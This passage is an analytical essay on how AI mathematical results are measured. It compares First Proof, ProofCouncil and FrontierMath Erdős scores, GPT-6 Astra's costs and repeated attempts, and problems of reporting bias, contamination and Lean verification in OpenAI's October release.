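The run records show that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced about 30,000 tokens on Problem 4, the hardest problem, and twice as many on Problem 7, which every system solved. In *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026), Mohammed Abouzaid says that scaffolding like ProofCouncil's makes a model persist. ProofCouncil spent $951 on Problem 4 and $44 on Problem 7, which is consistent with his claim.

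Some failures had nothing to do with mathematics. ProofCouncil failed Problem 6 because of server errors. A fourth system, Momus, passed only one problem using Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its low score is weak evidence about Gemini because its developers found signs that timing faults had corrupted at least four calls to the model.

In October, GPT-6 Astra gave adequate citations in 4 of its 10 proofs, and ProofCouncil in 7 of 10. The harness may have improved the citations more than the mathematics. A third of ProofCouncil's answers still received negative average scores for exposition.

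### Open problems with a fixed budget

First Proof needs new problems and new referees for every round. FrontierMath Erdős instead uses 68 conjectures that nobody had settled as of August 2026, and Lean checks the proofs. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose the 68 from 652 open conjectures for their interest and difficulty.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, each model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It can run programs and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but has no internet access. All the models use the same harness, so differences in their scores can't come from the harness alone, although it may suit some models better than others.

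A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 conjectures (3%). The other four models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, settled none. These scores are close together. A model with a 3% chance of settling each conjecture would settle none of the 68 about 13% of the time.

Repeated attempts give a clearer picture of GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI ran it again on most of the conjectures, with larger budgets and various changes to the harness:

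| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

GPT-6 Astra settled the two conjectures behind its official score every time, so luck does not explain that score. The other three conjectures show that a single failed attempt doesn't mean the model can't solve a problem. Epoch AI also made 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures, about three for each, and none succeeded. The model may still be able to solve some of them, since a model that succeeds a third of the time would fail three independent attempts about 30% of the time.

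Conjecture 1 shows how much a budget rule can matter. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of $n$ such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of $2^n$.

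The model found a disproof during the official run, but the disproof did not count because it exceeded the cost limit of $300. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the harness used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. When Epoch AI recalculated the costs, the disproof came to $405. The harness had also shown the model a remaining budget that was too high, and the model might have worked differently with the right figure.

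#### What the 3% measures

GPT-6 Astra solved 70% of the problems in First Proof's third batch and 3% of these conjectures. Much of the difference must come from difficulty, because mathematicians had already solved the First Proof problems with fairly short proofs. Unlike the First Proof problems, Erdős's conjectures also required answers in Lean, so a model that found a correct argument would still fail if it could not write it in Lean.

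That extra work can be enormous. Burnham cites the unit distance conjecture, another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model disproved in May. The written proof took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof used.

GPT-6 Astra ran out of budget in all of its official failures. The score doesn't show how often the model had a correct idea but no money left to formalize it. Mathematicians could find out by reading the transcripts and marking any correct informal proofs. If they found many, the score would mainly reflect the cost of formalization.

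The harness may have had little effect here. Adamczewski and Bloom report that neither its more elaborate features, such as delegating work to copies of the model, nor the collection of papers improved accuracy over a basic agent's on an earlier set of open conjectures. But the models tested then may have been unable to use either well.

By October 29, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from a single release by OpenAI on October 6. Those don't count towards any model's score, because OpenAI did not work under the benchmark's conditions. Solutions will also reach the training data of later models, so Epoch AI plans to leave out conjectures solved before a model's training ended, leaving 51 for a model trained after October.

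### Announced successes and OpenAI's October release

Companies usually announce mathematical results without a fixed set of problems or a fixed budget. Tao (2026) objected in a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, published as the essay *Mathematics in the age of AI*, that most evidence about AI's mathematical ability does not come from controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom divide this objection into four shortcomings: reporting bias, undisclosed costs, undisclosed human help and contamination. They add a fifth, the lack of comparison across models.

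The October release is a good test of these objections because it was very large and OpenAI disclosed more than before. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), it consisted of 722 papers on 372 open problems, all from a model OpenAI had not released.

**Reporting bias.** A list of successes doesn't show how often a model succeeds unless the failures are also known. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented "a selection of ten results". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying, without giving a number, that the company had tried other major problems and failed. For First Proof's informal trial in February, OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* explains that people chose the best of a few attempts on some problems.

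In October, OpenAI gave the number of problems it had tried, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts at about 4,000. The model produced results on 372 of them, or 9.3%. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 5.9% of those tried. Most of the other results are special cases.

Even this rate depends on which problems OpenAI chose. The release included proofs for 90 (18%) of the 500 problems that an AI ranked as most important. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) avoids this difficulty by testing models on conjectures sampled at random from recent papers.

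According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of this at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, counting them makes each result about 11 times as expensive, or $1,100 to $11,000. The corresponding figure for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős is about $10,000.

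**Human help.** *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model received most of the problems in a single prompt, which leaves little room for people to guide the work. But a prompt can contain a useful hint. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't check for hints in the prompts for the other 362 problems.

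**Contamination.** In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The claim embarrassed the company because GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Checking a proof in Lean can't rule out this kind of mistake, since a copied proof is as valid as a new one. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) compared the main ideas behind 38 groups of results from the 2026 release against earlier work. It found new constructions, familiar theorems in new settings, and adaptations that should have credited their sources more closely.

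OpenAI ran one unreleased model, so the release doesn't show whether another model would have solved the same problems. FrontierMath Erdős has a small overlap with these problems, but it requires a Lean proof within $300, and OpenAI's model did not have to meet that requirement. Running GPT-6 Astra on a random sample of the 4,000 problems, with the same prompts and computing budget, would show how much of the success was due to the new model.

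The release also shows why correctness must be checked separately. About 42% of the problems came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, according to Leech and colleagues. Neither number is large for a release of this size, but a success rate should count only the proofs that remain after checking.

### When one prompt starts hours of work

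A research problem given in a single prompt looks like an isolated problem. In First Proof's second batch, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received each question with the same short instructions, including "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". It returned one finished paper, which the referees graded like any other written proof.

But the system may do a great deal before it answers, and the number of prompts doesn't measure that work. Howlett reports that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro is several models combined in a framework that outsiders can't see, and that companies use additional models to check the main model's work and push it to continue. In October, GPT-6 Astra could also search the web. If a system searches, reads the results and changes its approach, the task is agentic even if the user typed only one message.

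FrontierMath Erdős also begins with one set of instructions, and then gives the model three days to run programs and check drafts in Lean. At the other extreme, a model could write a long proof after hours of reasoning without calling any tools. The problem would still be isolated, however many times the model corrected itself, because its only action would be the answer. For most of OpenAI's October results, the published information doesn't show which of these descriptions is closer to what happened.

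The comparison with ProofCouncil therefore measures the effect of adding a second harness to the one OpenAI had already built. The $36 run of GPT-6 Astra used OpenAI's own prompt, web search and any other machinery OpenAI had built in. The wording of the prompt alone can change a score a lot, as it did for Claude 4 Sonnet in GSM-Agent, so GPT-6 Astra might have scored differently with another team's prompt.

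First Proof could measure the model's own contribution by running GPT-6 Astra on the same problems with web search off and a fixed token limit, then turning search on, and then adding the outside harness. OpenAI would have to say which internal checks remained active in each run. Without that information, the seven problems that GPT-6 Astra solved measure the performance of OpenAI's whole product, and the underlying model's contribution remains unknown.
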